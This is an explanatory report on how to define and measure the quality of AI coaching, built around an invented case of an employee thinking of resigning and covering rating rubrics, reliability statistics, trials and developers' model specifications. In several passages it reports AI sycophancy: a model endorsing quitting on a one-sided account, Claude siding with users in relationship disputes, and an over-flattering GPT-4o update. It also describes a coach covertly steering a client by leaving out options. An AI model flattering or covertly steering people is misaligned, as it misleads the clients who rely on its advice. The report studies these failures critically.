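# Specifying and measuring the quality of AI coaching

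## What does an AI coach produce, and why is its quality hard to measure?

An AI coach is a conversational AI system that helps a person set and pursue goals, solve a personal problem or make a decision. Some firms build chatbots only for coaching, such as those that employers buy for their staff. People also use general chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for coaching, though their makers did not design them mainly as coaches. The client is the person who receives the coaching, even if someone else pays for it.

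Both kinds of system produce words: questions, summaries, encouragement, suggestions and plans. The client wants a change in her work, health or relationships, which happens outside the conversation, often much later. A developer trying to improve an AI coach, or an employer choosing between two, can examine what the coach says but needs to know whether the client achieves that change.

The use is common enough to matter. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes Claude, took a random sample of a million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered it for unique users, leaving about 639,000. An automatic classifier marked roughly 6% of these as requests for personal guidance, in which people asked what they themselves should do. Health and wellness made up 27% of the requests and careers 26%. Claude's users don't represent the general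 public and the classifier makes mistakes, so the figures indicate only orders of magnitude.

### Coaching, advice, tutoring and therapy

Coaches have never agreed on a definition of coaching. The International Coaching Federation, in its *Artificial Intelligence Coaching Framework and Standards* (2024), calls it "partnering with clients in a thought-provoking and creative process" that inspires them to make the most of their potential. Passmore, Tee and Rutschmann (2025), in *‘Getting better all the time’*, define coaching agents by their purpose, to distinguish them from bots that instruct or pass on knowledge. A coaching agent, in their definition, converses with users to strengthen their personal responsibility, self-awareness and capacity to choose. Potel and Kumashiro (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Personal Coach*, a review of the evidence from education and health, count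 a system as coaching when it goes beyond factual answers and supports at least one of clarifying goals, self-reflection, feedback, planning, motivation or behaviour change. Of the three definitions, theirs fits general chatbots best, because the same chatbot can coach at one moment and convert currencies at the next.

An adviser recommends a course of action, whereas a coach in the strict sense helps the client work one out and leaves the choice to her. A tutor teaches known material, usually for an exam, which provides a ready measure of success. A psychotherapist diagnoses and treats mental-health problems. The International Coaching Federation's *Referring a Client to Therapy* (2021) advises coaches that a client may benefit from seeing a mental-health professional when unresolved emotional issues keep her from moving forward.

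Real systems mix these activities. To meet the basic level of the International Coaching Federation's standard, an application must be mostly non-directive, drawing clients out more than it instructs them, but it must also offer some directive exchanges and warn clients that it does not serve mental-health needs. General chatbots lean towards instruction. In *Substance over Style*, a Google study of five coaching agents (Srinivas, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the directive agent took little engineering because a simple prompt to act as a health coach was enough to make the base model offer solutions first.

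Bachkirova and Kemp (2024), in *'AI coaching'*, would not call any of this coaching. They list six essential characteristics of coaching in organisations: joint inquiry, making sense of experience with a focus on action, a basis in values, close attention to context, a relationship of trust, and a contract between the parties. They argue that stand-alone AI cannot meet these even in principle, because it has no experience of its own and cannot answer for harm. They suggest "digitally assisted self-coaching" as an honest label. Much of this argument is about what a coach is, and a reader who accepts it can still ask whether the client ends up better off. Their point about context is harder to set aside because it affects measurement as much as definition.

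### Whether to resign: an invented case

An employee writes to an AI coach late on a Sunday evening. Her manager has taken her off a project and criticised her in front of colleagues, she is sleeping badly, and she has drafted a resignation letter. She asks whether she should hand it in the next day.

The coach could endorse the plan, or question it by asking what she hopes will be different afterwards or how long her savings would last. It could propose steps such as talking to the manager, requesting a transfer, or looking for another job before she gives notice. Or it could refer her to an employment lawyer, the personnel department, or a doctor.

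Any of these could be right. A plain yes may serve her best if the manager is harassing her and she has enough money for six months, but it could do her serious harm if one bad week followed three good years. Anthropic uses a nearly identical situation to illustrate sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users more than the facts or their interests warrant. In its example, a model tells someone that quitting tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call". The fault is that the model gives a confident verdict based on one side of the story.

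### One reply, one conversation, a course of coaching

A rater can judge a single reply from the coach, a whole conversation, or a course of coaching that lasts months. Developers often judge single replies, because they can generate two replies to the same message and ask which is better. Professional assessors of human coaches judge whole conversations. Passmore and colleagues had such assessors mark transcripts of entire sessions with an AI coach, and they set aside sessions shorter than ten minutes as too brief to assess. Outcome trials usually cover a course of coaching. *Systematic review exploring human, AI, and hybrid health coaching* (Loughnane, Laiti and colleagues, 2025) includes 35 studies, with programmes lasting from one week to twelve months.

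A series of good replies can still make a poor conversation. "What would have to change for you to stay?" is a sensible question to ask the employee, but after ten like it in a row she may leave before she has heard anything she can use. Similarly, warm and thoughtful conversations can make up a poor course of coaching if she returns every Sunday to complain about the same manager but does nothing about it at work. She may also resent a blunt reply at first and act on it two months later.

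### Why there is no answer key

Srinivas and colleagues list eight features that separate coaching conversations from tasks such as coding and mathematics, including goals that start out ambiguous and then change, needs that the user leaves unspoken, and the lack of any single correct answer. In contrast, a programmer can check code by running it on a test input and comparing the output with the expected result, and repeating the test gives the same result. A student's answer to a mathematics problem can be checked against a known answer.

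The employee's goal may change during the conversation. She asks about resigning, but twenty minutes later she might say that she wants an apology, or that she has disliked the whole profession for years. Good coaching often brings about that sort of shift, and the International Coaching Federation requires applications to let clients explore and set alternative goals. Yet a coach graded against a key written on Sunday evening would lose marks for it. Scoring progress towards whatever goal she ends up with would avoid that mistake, but a coach could then score well by steering her towards an easy goal. Bachkirova and Kemp also point to a dispute among coaches over whether reaching goals is the right criterion.

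The coach also has only the client's account. She may leave out two missed deadlines because she is ashamed of them or thinks they are irrelevant. When Anthropic's researchers looked at conversations about relationships, they found cases where Claude agreed outright that the other party was in the wrong, based only on the user's account. A rater who reads the transcript has no further information, so he can judge whether the reply was reasonable given what the client wrote, but not whether it was right. The argument from context is strong here. Bachkirova and Kemp remark that if people's situations were less complex, an excellent manual of hard and fast rules would exist and AI could excel at guiding people through it.

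The benefits of coaching take time to appear. Passmore and colleagues cite Kirkpatrick's four levels for evaluating training: the learner's reaction, what she learned, how her behaviour changed, and the impact on her performance at work. A developer can collect the employee's reaction within minutes, but the impact may take a year to show. By then, other changes, such as a reorganisation or a new manager, will also have affected her performance. Early results may not predict later ones. Potel and Kumashiro found that users generally received purpose-built coaching chatbots well and that the chatbots could support short-term motivation, but effects on sustained outcomes were inconsistent.

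Even a perfect record of the employee's next year would not show how much the coaching helped her. If she resigns and likes her new job twelve months later, she might have resigned anyway, or got the same advice from her sister. The benefit of the coaching is the difference between how her life went and how it would have gone without the coaching. Nobody observes the latter, which researchers call the counterfactual. Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts cannot supply it, because they do not show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom people would have asked instead.

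Some parts of a coach's output have right answers. A tester can check whether the system gave the employee the correct notice period and whether it told her that it is not human. The International Coaching Federation asks for tests of measurable properties and for expert review of content. Once a system is in use, the federation also asks for evidence on whether clients are satisfied and whether the coaching works. A coach could get every fact and disclosure right and still give the employee bad advice.

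### Terms for measuring quality

The target is the benefit that the coaching should produce, such as a working life that the employee finds better a year from now. Nobody can measure that on Sunday night, so evaluators use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the target, such as a star rating at the end of the chat. Process measures score what the coach does in the conversation, such as whether it asked about her savings, while outcome measures score what changes for the client afterwards, such as whether she is sleeping better in three months. A plausible proxy can fail to track the target. For example, Potel and Kumashiro cite a study of human coaching in which clients' satisfaction with the coaching relationship did not predict successful outcomes.

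Reliability is how consistently a measure gives the same result across raters or occasions, and validity is how well it measures what evaluators want to measure. The number of words in the coach's reply is perfectly reliable, since any two people will get the same count, but it is nearly worthless as a measure of whether the reply helps the employee. A very unreliable measure, however, cannot be valid. If two experts' scores for the same conversations are uncorrelated, a score from one of them picked at random cannot be a good guide to quality.

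For ratings on a scale, researchers often report reliability as an intraclass correlation (ICC). This is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the conversations, as opposed to disagreement among the raters. In its simplest form:

ICC = variance between conversations ÷ (variance between conversations + variance from disagreement)

Suppose several experts score fifty conversations like the employee's from 1 to 10. If the variance between conversations is 3 and the variance from disagreement is 1, the ICC is 3 ÷ 4, or 0.75. An ICC near 1 means that raters agree closely on which conversations are better, while one near 0 means that knowing which conversation was scored barely helps to predict the score. The ICC depends on the sample as well as on the raters. If the fifty conversations were all about equally good, with a variance between them of only 0.5, the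 same experts with the same disagreement would get 0.33. Averaging scores across raters also raises the ICC, to 0.9 in the first example with three experts per conversation, so the ICC for a single rater is a different quantity from the ICC for an average.

The standardised effect size d is the difference between two groups' means divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores scatter around their group's mean. If employees who used the coach rate their working lives at 6.5 out of 10 on average, those who did not rate theirs at 6.0, and the standard deviation is 2, then d is 0.25. By a common convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.25 means that a randomly chosen user of the coach has about a 57% chance of scoring above a randomly chosen non-user, where 50% would mean no difference.

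Such a comparison proves little if people chose whether to use the AI coach, because those who did may have been more determined to begin with. A randomised controlled trial avoids this problem by assigning people at random. Researchers might take 400 employees who are thinking of resigning, randomly assign 200 of them to the AI coach, and compare the two groups six months later. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in savings, temperament and managers, so the group without the AI coach stands in for the missing counterfactual. Because this counterfactual applies only to the group, no trial can establish whether a particular employee was right to resign, or which reply in a conversation made the difference. The result also depends on whether the other 200 receive nothing, a human coach or a leaflet.

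Trials also have practical problems. Loughnane and colleagues cite a pooled estimate that 43% of participants drop out of digital health programmes. If people who dislike the coach leave while similar people in the other group stay, the groups are no longer comparable. Only seven of the 35 studies in the Loughnane review were full-scale randomised trials.

### Training on human feedback

Many AI coaches now run on large language models. Developers first train such a model to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of writing, which makes it fluent but not necessarily helpful. Later they train it on judgements of its replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare replies to the same message and pick the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, and adjust the language model so that the reward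 model scores its replies higher. A language model can also judge the replies in place of people. To reduce sycophancy, Anthropic had Claude write two responses to each of a set of invented relationship problems, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well they followed the company's written principles for the model.

In the resignation case, a human rater might compare a reply that praises the employee's courage with one that asks about her savings. The rater chooses within a minute or two, has never met the manager, and will not learn how the year went. Many thousands of such choices shape which kind of reply the finished system tends to give.

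## What counts as good coaching, and who decides?

A rater who prefers one reply to another must have some benefit in mind, and two careful raters may be thinking of different benefits. Coaching could target any of at least six.

The simplest of the six standards is the client's stated preference, by which the coach does well if it gives her the help she asks for. But what she wants may change once she has slept, learned the facts and thought it over, so a developer might aim for the preference she would hold after reflection. Progress on goals is how far she gets toward what she set out to do. Well-being covers her mood, health, relationships and whatever else makes her life go well for her, even if she never made any of it a goal. Many coaches also want the client to get better at making her own decisions, so that she can handle next year's problem without them. The last standard, sound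 and safe advice, is about what the coach says more than how the client's life turns out. The advice should fit the known facts and not expose her to serious harm.

### The resignation case, scored six ways

These targets often rank replies similarly. A reply that gives the employee the wrong notice period does badly on nearly all of them. With a few more facts about her case, the targets rank the replies differently. She has enough savings for two months and has slept badly for four weeks. She hopes the coach will say yes, and she tells it that her goal is to stop working for this manager by the end of the month. The table ranks the four possible replies under each target, from 3 for the best to 0 for the worst. The ranks are judgements about an invented case, and a reader could reasonably swap some adjacent ranks.

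| Target | Endorse the plan | Question it | Propose steps | Refer her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated preference | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Preference after reflection | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Progress on her goal | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Well-being | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Ability to decide | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Sound and safe advice | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Endorsing the plan ranks highest on stated preference, because she wants a yes, and on progress, because resigning gets her away from the manager on time. Proposing steps ranks highest on reflection, if we assume that once rested she would want to keep her salary until she has another job. It also ranks highest on well-being, since a transfer could end the daily conflict without leaving her short of money. Asking questions gives her good practice for the next decision, because she has to weigh the options herself. The referral is the safest reply, because a doctor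 should look into a month of poor sleep and a lawyer can tell her whether resigning would weaken a claim against the manager.

The ranks depend on the facts of the case. If the manager were harassing her and she had enough savings to live on for a year, endorsing the plan might well rank first for well-being.

Adding up the columns does not settle the dispute, because an evaluator still has to decide how much each of the six targets matters, which is what the dispute was about. With equal weights, proposing steps scores highest with 13 points, against 8 for questions, 8 for the referral and 7 for the endorsement. If the evaluator counts safety four times instead of once, the referral scores higher than the steps, by 17 to 16.

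A small published test of real products also shows how far a verdict can depend on the criterion. In *AI for life strategy advice*, a writer with a doctorate in philosophy gave eight tools and models a page of life goals and asked for improvements. The writer scored the answers from −5 to +5 for insight, meaning whether they recast the goals in a way that could make the writer wiser. Sybil, a commercial guidance app, scored 0 for praising the goals and offering practical suggestions for achieving each one. An evaluator who cared about progress on existing goals might have ranked it near the top. When a reader suggested stronger models, the writer tried three more and gave them between 1 and 3, marking them down mainly because they accepted the goals as stated. These are one person's scores for a handful of answers, so they are poor evidence about the products themselves.

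### Drawing out solutions or recommending them

Coaches have a similar disagreement. A facilitative coach draws solutions out of the client by listening, asking questions and reflecting back what she says. A directive coach recommends a solution. The International Coaching Federation, which defines coaching as a partnership, favors the facilitative approach. It groups its competencies for human coaches into four domains: ethics and an open, curious mindset; building the relationship; communicating; and cultivating learning and growth. The competencies include listening actively and "evokes awareness" (helping the client see her situation afresh), but they don't include giving correct advice.

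The facilitative side has good arguments. The employee knows her workplace far better than the coach does. She is likely to be more committed to a plan she made herself, and making it gives her practice. A coach who recommends something too early also risks being confidently wrong. In the life-goals test, an app called Auren quickly told the writer that they were pursuing too many goals. It scored −2, largely because it had little evidence for the claim. A tool that asked three pointed questions about each goal scored 1.

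But questions cannot draw out knowledge the client does not have. Reflection won't tell the employee how long her notice period is, or that in some countries she could lose unemployment benefit by resigning. Questions can also hide a recommendation. A coach who asks a neutral-sounding question like "How long would your savings last?" three times makes his view clear without having to defend it.

Part of the dispute disappears if we distinguish between directing facts, process and choice. A coach can supply facts, such as what two months' savings will cover. It can direct the process, for instance by suggesting that the client list her options before choosing. Or it can tell her what to choose. The arguments for facilitative coaching apply most strongly to the choice and hardly at all to the facts. The federation's AI standard fits this distinction fairly well. At its advanced level, an application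 should estimate how likely the client is to reach her goal and analyse the probable and long-term consequences of her chosen solution, which is a good deal of direction about facts. The same level permits direction only when "science suggests additional supports are most appropriate", but a developer would struggle to find a study that settles when to advise an employee against resigning.

### What the standard asks a developer to test

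The AI standard keeps the four domains and adds two more, one for assurance and testing and one for technical matters such as security. At the basic level, a provider must:

- collect clients' comments on whether the system works, and run basic studies of the claims made for it;
- test it on a "sufficiently large and diverse" group of clients;
- monitor accuracy and bias, and occasionally check the quality of the training data;
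- have at least one coaching expert review the design;
- show that the system has a basic grasp of the client's context and avoids offensive replies;
- study how easy the system is to use.

The advanced level calls for regular surveys, rigorous studies with varied groups of clients, and repeated reviews by a panel of experts. The federation's glossary describes formal studies as research, such as experiments, that can support claims about cause.

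These requests are sensible, but the standard does not specify how many clients are enough, which outcome should improve, or by how much. Providers may certify themselves, and they may claim to meet only some elements of the standard. Two systems could therefore both conform even if one is designed to satisfy clients and the other to help them reach their goals.

### Is the client the final authority on her own good?

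One option is to let the client choose among the targets. Only she knows how the criticism in front of her colleagues felt, or how much she would mind a year on a lower salary. She, not the coach, will also have to live with the result. Some philosophers go further and hold that what is good for a person is getting what she wants. On that view, the client can be wrong about how to get what she wants, for example by expecting a new job to bring her respect, but not about what is ultimately good for her.

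The objection is that people often misjudge their own good. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) draws on a long line of psychological research showing that people's choices depend on how the options are framed, that they misjudge high and low probabilities, and that they often settle for the first acceptable option. The employee is also tired, angry and writing late at night, and people often prefer advice that agrees with them. A coach that treats what she wants on Sunday evening as final may leave her worse off on Monday.

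The usual reply is that overriding her would be paternalism, which means interfering with someone's choice for her own good without her consent. The adviser who thinks he knows better may be wrong, and even if he is right, he treats an adult as a child. John Stuart Mill held in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's own good is a reason to argue or plead with him, but not to compel him.

Mill's test gives an AI coach a lot of freedom, because the coach can't stop anyone from resigning. It can disagree, ask about savings or decline to endorse the plan, and the decision is still hers. But it could also steer her without her noticing, by leaving out the option of a transfer or dwelling on frightening stories about unemployment. This would bypass her judgement even though it forces nothing on her. A rough check is whether the method would still work if the coach explained it to her. Concealing an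 option fails this check, unlike asking an open question about money. The check matters more for a system with millions of users than for a human coach, because one company's idea of a good life could influence all of them.

The preference she would hold after reflection looks like a compromise, since it defers to the client but to a calmer and better-informed version of her. The difficulty is that nobody can observe that preference, and her choices do not reveal it. Tan and colleagues describe the model that AI researchers most often use to infer preferences from choices:

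probability of a choice ∝ exp(β × expected utility of that choice)

Utility here measures how good an option is for the person, and β measures how reliably she picks the better one. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she almost always chooses the best. With two options, the odds of choosing one over the other are exp(β × the difference in utility). Suppose people in the employee's position resign 88% of the time. The odds are then about 7.4 to 1, so β times the difference must be about 2. Resigning might be better by 2 units for people with a β of 1, or by 4 units for more erratic people with a β of 0.5. The equation also holds if β is −1 and resigning is *worse* by 2 units, which would mean these people usually choose the worse option. The choices are identical in all three cases. Tan and colleagues cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that even a preference for simpler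 explanations does not rule out absurd ones like the third.

A developer who claims to serve what the client would prefer on reflection has therefore added his own assumptions about where she goes wrong. He could wait a year and ask whether she is glad of the advice, but the advice may have shaped her answer. Tan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values instead of finding them ready-made. Coaching is part of that process, so it can change the standard by which the client later judges it.

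They propose that an AI system should aim to meet the norms of its role, such as the role of a good assistant, rather than to satisfy preferences, and that everyone with a stake in the role should have a say in those norms. For a coach, the norms might include being honest about the savings, admitting that it has heard only one side of the story, and leaving the decision to her. One advantage is that the coach could decline to call her plan sound without claiming to know what is good for her better than she does, just as an accountant who refuses to falsify a tax return makes no such claim about his client.

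However, role norms don't settle which response a coach should give. They probably rule out a flat yes based on a one-sided account, but they permit questions, steps and referrals. Someone also has to negotiate them. A working group of seven people wrote the International Coaching Federation's standard, which is a set of role norms for AI coaches, and finalised it with an outside expert on professional standards. Several members had ties to companies that make AI coaching products. The federation lists none of the seven as a representative of clients or of employers who buy coaching. Tan and colleagues offer their arguments as a research agenda and do not claim to have proved any one thesis.

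### When the employer pays

If the client's employer has bought the coach, the employer has its own goals for the coaching. It may want her to stay, to perform better or to avoid consulting a lawyer. If it judges the coach by how many staff are still there after six months, proposing a transfer scores well and endorsing her resignation scores worst, regardless of which is better for her. Referring her to an employment lawyer was the safest reply for her, but it is the reply the employer would least like to see.

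The federation advises organisations that buy an AI coach to check that it fits their goals and their safeguarding policy. It also wants the system to agree on purposes with the client and "relevant stakeholders". The standard has no rule for what the coach should do when the client and the stakeholders want different things. A human coach can discuss the conflict with both sides before starting, but an employee who opens an app may never learn what her employer hopes to get from it.

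Privacy also affects quality. If the employee suspects that the personnel department can read her messages, she may not mention the resignation letter, and the coach will advise her on a milder problem than she has. At the basic level, the provider must document who inside its organisation can see client data and what access users have, where "users" includes the organisation buying the system. Only the advanced level requires a public list of everyone who may have access. The advanced requirement seems a more suitable minimum for a coach sold to employers. Without it, a high satisfaction score could come largely from people who didn't mention their real problems.

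### What OpenAI and Anthropic have written down

Coaching standards don't cover most people who use a general chatbot as a coach. The nearest equivalent is the document in which the chatbot's maker describes how it wants the model to behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution.

OpenAI gives great weight to the user's own choices. One aim of its *Model Spec* (2025), as revised that October, is to maximise users' autonomy as far as safety allows. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, published with an earlier version in February 2025, says models should "empower users to make their own best decisions" and have no agenda of their own, but still offer critical feedback. On flattery, OpenAI wants the model to be a "firm sounding board", a phrase from the February text quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"*. The relevant sentence on users' longer-term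 interests appears in *Enterprise Sycophancy* (2026), a set of research notes: the assistant "may politely push back" when a request conflicts with the user's best interests. The word "may" permits pushback without requiring it, so a tester could not use that sentence alone to fail a model for keeping quiet.

The company has since added rules on reliance. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the October 2025 revision introduced a section called "Respect real-world ties", which discourages language that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. Its examples include relationship advice and loneliness. The August 2026 revision clarified how the model should handle false or unsupported premises, which matters when a client's account of her manager leaves out two missed deadlines. In a March 2026 post, *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI also commits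 to optimising for benefit to users rather than for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them.

These rules differ in strength. OpenAI ranks its own root-level rules highest, followed by system-level rules, developers' instructions and then users' instructions. The section on real-world ties is at root level, so nobody can switch it off. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the rule against sycophancy at user level in the February 2025 version, which makes it a default that users and developers can override. A firm that builds a coaching app for employers on the model counts as a developer, so it could ask for a more flattering coach within the limits of the higher-level rules.

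Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more openly on reflection. Anthropic asks Claude to give weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as her immediate interests, without being paternalistic. Claude should not flatter her or encourage engagement or reliance that does not serve her. Reliance is acceptable if she would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, and Claude can simply write it. If a user relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about her having other people to turn to. This approach handles easy cases well, but the difficulty with reflective preferences remains, because Claude has to guess what the employee would endorse.

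Both documents weigh against telling her that quitting tomorrow sounds right. Neither ranks the other three replies. A specification also cannot guarantee how a model will behave, and OpenAI presents the Model Spec as a target and does not claim that its models already meet it. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow their developers' specifications, cites the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic even though OpenAI's rules prohibited sycophancy. OpenAI has since released Model Spec Evals, a set of tests of how closely its models follow the document. Such tests can show whether a model pushed back, but not whether pushing back helped the client.

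### From a target to a usable specification

Before developers can measure whether an AI coach meets a target, they have to define the target precisely enough that the coach could fail to meet it. If the target is the client's own ability to decide, they could specify that employees who consult the coach about leaving a job should be better, two months later, at thinking through a new career decision alone.

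Next he chooses observable signs. A client who has improved might compare several options, check the facts she relies on and say what would change her mind. Feeling more confident is a worse sign, because confidence can rise without any gain in skill. He then needs an instrument, a procedure that turns the signs into a score. It could be a short written exercise about an unfamiliar dilemma. Two raters would mark it with a written rubric, without knowing which coach the client used.

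The last step is to state, before collecting any data, what result would change a decision, because otherwise the developer could explain away almost any result afterwards. Suppose he is deciding whether to replace a coach that proposes steps with one that mainly asks questions, and he randomly assigns 200 employees to each. The 95% margin of error on the standardised effect size d is then about 0.2 either way. He might decide to switch only if the whole range is above zero, where positive values favour the coach that asks questions. A d of 0.25 gives a range of roughly 0.05 to 0.45, so he would switch. A d of 0.1 gives −0.1 to 0.3, so he would keep the present coach or run a larger trial. He could add that he will not switch, whatever the result of the exercise, if noticeably more of the employees who had the questioning coach have resigned with no income to fall back on.

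Kirkpatrick's four levels help to sort the possible instruments by what they can detect.

| Level | What the evaluator asks | A measure for the employee | When it is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction | Did she find it useful? | Star rating after the chat | The same evening |
| Learning | Does she know or can she do something new? | The written decision exercise | Within weeks |
| Behaviour | Does she act differently? | Whether she asked for a transfer or looked for work before giving notice | Weeks to months |
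| Results | What came of it? | Her sleep, income and satisfaction with work | Six months to a year |

Stated preference belongs mostly with reaction, and the ability to decide with learning. Progress on goals may count as behaviour if her goal was to have a difficult conversation, or as a result if it was to get a better job. Well-being belongs with results. The preference she would hold after reflection doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories, because the closest measure is her reaction a year later.

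None of the levels in the table measures whether advice is sound and safe, because each begins with the client's response. The employee could like a reply, learn from it and act on it, and never discover that it gave her the wrong notice period. For the same reason, the levels exclude an expert's marks for listening or for evoking awareness. Assessing the advice or these skills requires a process measure, which a developer can apply to test conversations before any client relies on the system.

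## Can experts judge coaching by reading the conversation?

An experienced coach who reads the employee's Sunday-night conversation can tell whether the AI coach missed a warning sign, ignored what she said or got her notice period wrong. Reading it takes minutes, and nobody has to wait a year for the result. The expert's rating is more useful if other experts would give a similar one and if clients do better after conversations that experts rate highly.

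### Running an expert rating

Evaluators first choose which conversations to rate, and a skewed sample can determine the result. Passmore and colleagues recruited 43 managers to bring a workplace problem to an AI coach. Afterwards, each manager could save the conversation for the researchers or delete it, and 27 saved theirs. The researchers excluded ten of these as too short or unfocused, which left 17. Managers who had a bad session may have been more likely to delete it. A random sample of all conversations avoids this problem but will contain few dangerous ones, so evaluators may also want a separate sample of conversations that mention illness or self-harm.

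Next they write the rubric. A criterion such as "shows empathy" leaves each rater to guess what counts, so a good rubric has anchors, which are examples of what earns each mark. *Think FAST* (Neary, Fulton and colleagues, 2025) describes a rubric for Coach Iris, an AI health coach for patients in weight-loss treatment. Its examples of harmful replies include telling a patient "you might have a cardiovascular disease" or "try eating less calories".

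Raters then practise. The five people who tested the Coach Iris rubric scored the same 12 conversations independently, compared their results and changed the rubric where it had caused disagreement. They then shadowed a health-coaching professional, who had to certify them before they could work alone. Some fields train raters for much longer. A laboratory at Sweden's Karolinska Institute codes recordings of motivational interviewing, a counselling style that helps clients voice their own reasons for change. Its coders received 120 hours of initial training, according to *The dissemination of motivational interviewing in Swedish county councils*, and continued to attend three-hour sessions every week, according to *Motivational interviewing may facilitate professional interactions with inspectees during environmental inspections*.

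Raters should not know whether a person or a machine produced the words they are judging, because they may mark a machine more harshly or more kindly. Removing the name is often not enough. *DIGITAL COACH* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026), which studied coaching in software such as Excel and Blender, used a synthetic voice to read out both human and model utterances so that the delivery would not reveal the source. In the Passmore study, the assessors knew they were marking an AI coach.

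At least two raters should score each conversation separately. The evaluators should calculate how well the scores agree before the raters discuss their differences, because raters who have settled on a joint score agree by definition. Neary and colleagues recommend three raters, two to score and one to break ties. In *The MIPAM trial*, a study of motivational interviewing and exercise among older adults, two coders worked alone and then reached a consensus. Passmore and colleagues had a second assessor review the first one's marks, which is a weaker check than a separate rating, and they report no measure of agreement.

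### Agreement corrected for chance

When raters mark conversations acceptable or unacceptable instead of scoring them on a scale, the percentage on which they agree can be a very misleading measure of reliability if nearly every conversation passes. Suppose two experts each mark the same 100 conversations.

| | Expert B: acceptable | Expert B: unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Expert A: acceptable | 91 | 4 |
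| Expert A: unacceptable | 4 | 1 |

They agree on 92 conversations out of 100, which sounds excellent. Yet each expert passes 95% of the conversations. If both had handed out passes at random at that rate, they would both have passed 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%, and both have failed another 0.25%. Luck alone would therefore give 90.5% agreement. Cohen's kappa (κ) measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the raters achieved:

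κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ is (0.92 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. At least one expert failed each of nine conversations, but both experts failed only one of the nine. A developer could not rely on this pair to find unsafe conversations.

Like the intraclass correlation, kappa depends on the mix of conversations as well as on the raters. If the same experts had agreed on 92% of a sample in which each failed half the conversations, κ would be 0.84. A low κ can therefore result from rare failures as well as careless raters, so evaluators do best to publish the whole table. In the software study, three trained annotators reached a κ of 0.79 when they labelled the purpose of each utterance, such as directing the learner or asking for information, and 0.76 when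 they labelled the coaching method. Those are good figures, but people generally find it easier to agree on whether a sentence is a question than on how good the question is.

### Why a safety failure should not average out

The Coach Iris rubric has four domains, whose initials give the FAST framework its name. Fidelity is how well the coach follows methods for changing behaviour, for instance by exploring a patient's circumstances before advising her. Accuracy is whether the coach understands the question correctly and gives correct information. Safety is whether it notices signs of physical or mental risk and refers the patient to a professional when she needs one. Tone includes being kind, not blaming the patient and respecting her choices. Raters mark each domain acceptable or unacceptable, then mark the conversation as a whole.

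They can also mark single messages and tag the reason, such as "too long" or "hallucination" (a falsehood presented as fact). Marking at both levels lets them distinguish a decent conversation with a few clumsy messages from one that a single message ruins. However, an unmarked message counts as acceptable, so a hurried rater who leaves bad messages unmarked makes the coach look better than it is.

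Neary and colleagues originally averaged the four domain scores to get the overall mark, but later dropped the average. An average can hide a serious safety failure. Suppose each domain is scored from 1 to 5 and a patient mentions chest pain. A charming, well-informed coach that carries on discussing recipes scores 5 for fidelity, accuracy and tone but 1 for safety, an average of 4. A duller coach that tells her to seek help at once scores 4 for fidelity, tone and safety and 3 for accuracy, an average of 3.75. The average ranks the dangerous coach first, even though high scores in other domains don't make up for ignoring chest pain. A safety gate prevents this by failing any conversation that fails on safety, whatever its other scores.

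In FAST, a rater who fails a conversation in one domain must consider failing it overall but may still pass it. The team removed a middle grade for "concerning" replies so that raters had to decide whether a reply was fit for patients. It also told raters to mark conservatively when in doubt. Staff separately screen patients' messages for severe symptoms, pregnancy and other risks, and alert the patient's healthcare provider by email.

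Gates don't distinguish between coaches that pass, so a developer still needs finer scores to choose between them. Detecting rare failures also takes large samples. If a coach fails on safety in 1% of conversations, raters who recognise every failure they read would still miss the problem about 37% of the time in a random sample of 100 conversations, and about 5% of the time in a sample of 300. Neary and colleagues have all worked for Allurion Technologies, the company behind the coach, and have not yet tested how well FAST raters agree with one another.

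### An AI coach marked as if it were human

Passmore and colleagues gave their 17 transcripts to four experienced assessors from the International Coaching Federation, who marked them with the federation's rubric for human coaches. The AI coach, Alpina, ran on GPT-4 Turbo with extra instructions from its developer, evoach. The federation's credentials, from lowest to highest, are Associate, Professional and Master. Alpina reached at least the Associate standard throughout.

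| Competency | Level shown | Main shortcoming |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical practice | Associate | Doubts about its grasp of subtle ethical issues |
| Coaching mindset | Associate | Formulaic empathy and constant summarising |
| Agreements with the client | Professional | Could not judge when to agree on a new focus |
| Trust and safety | Professional | Some statements sounded mechanical |
| Presence | Associate, partly Professional | Left no pauses for reflection |
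| Active listening | Many Professional elements | Missed shifts in the client's energy |
| Evoking awareness | Associate, close to Professional | Made no metaphors of its own |
| Client growth | Associate | Actions not always clearly defined |

Human candidates choose which two sessions to submit. Passmore and colleagues conclude that, on the same terms, Alpina's best two sessions would have earned an Associate credential.

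That is an achievement for a chatbot, but mostly one of style. Alpina's developers had told the model that it was accredited under the federation's competencies and had forbidden it to give advice or suggestions. The assessors then marked it against the same competencies. A coach that gave the employee the facts she needed might have scored worse.

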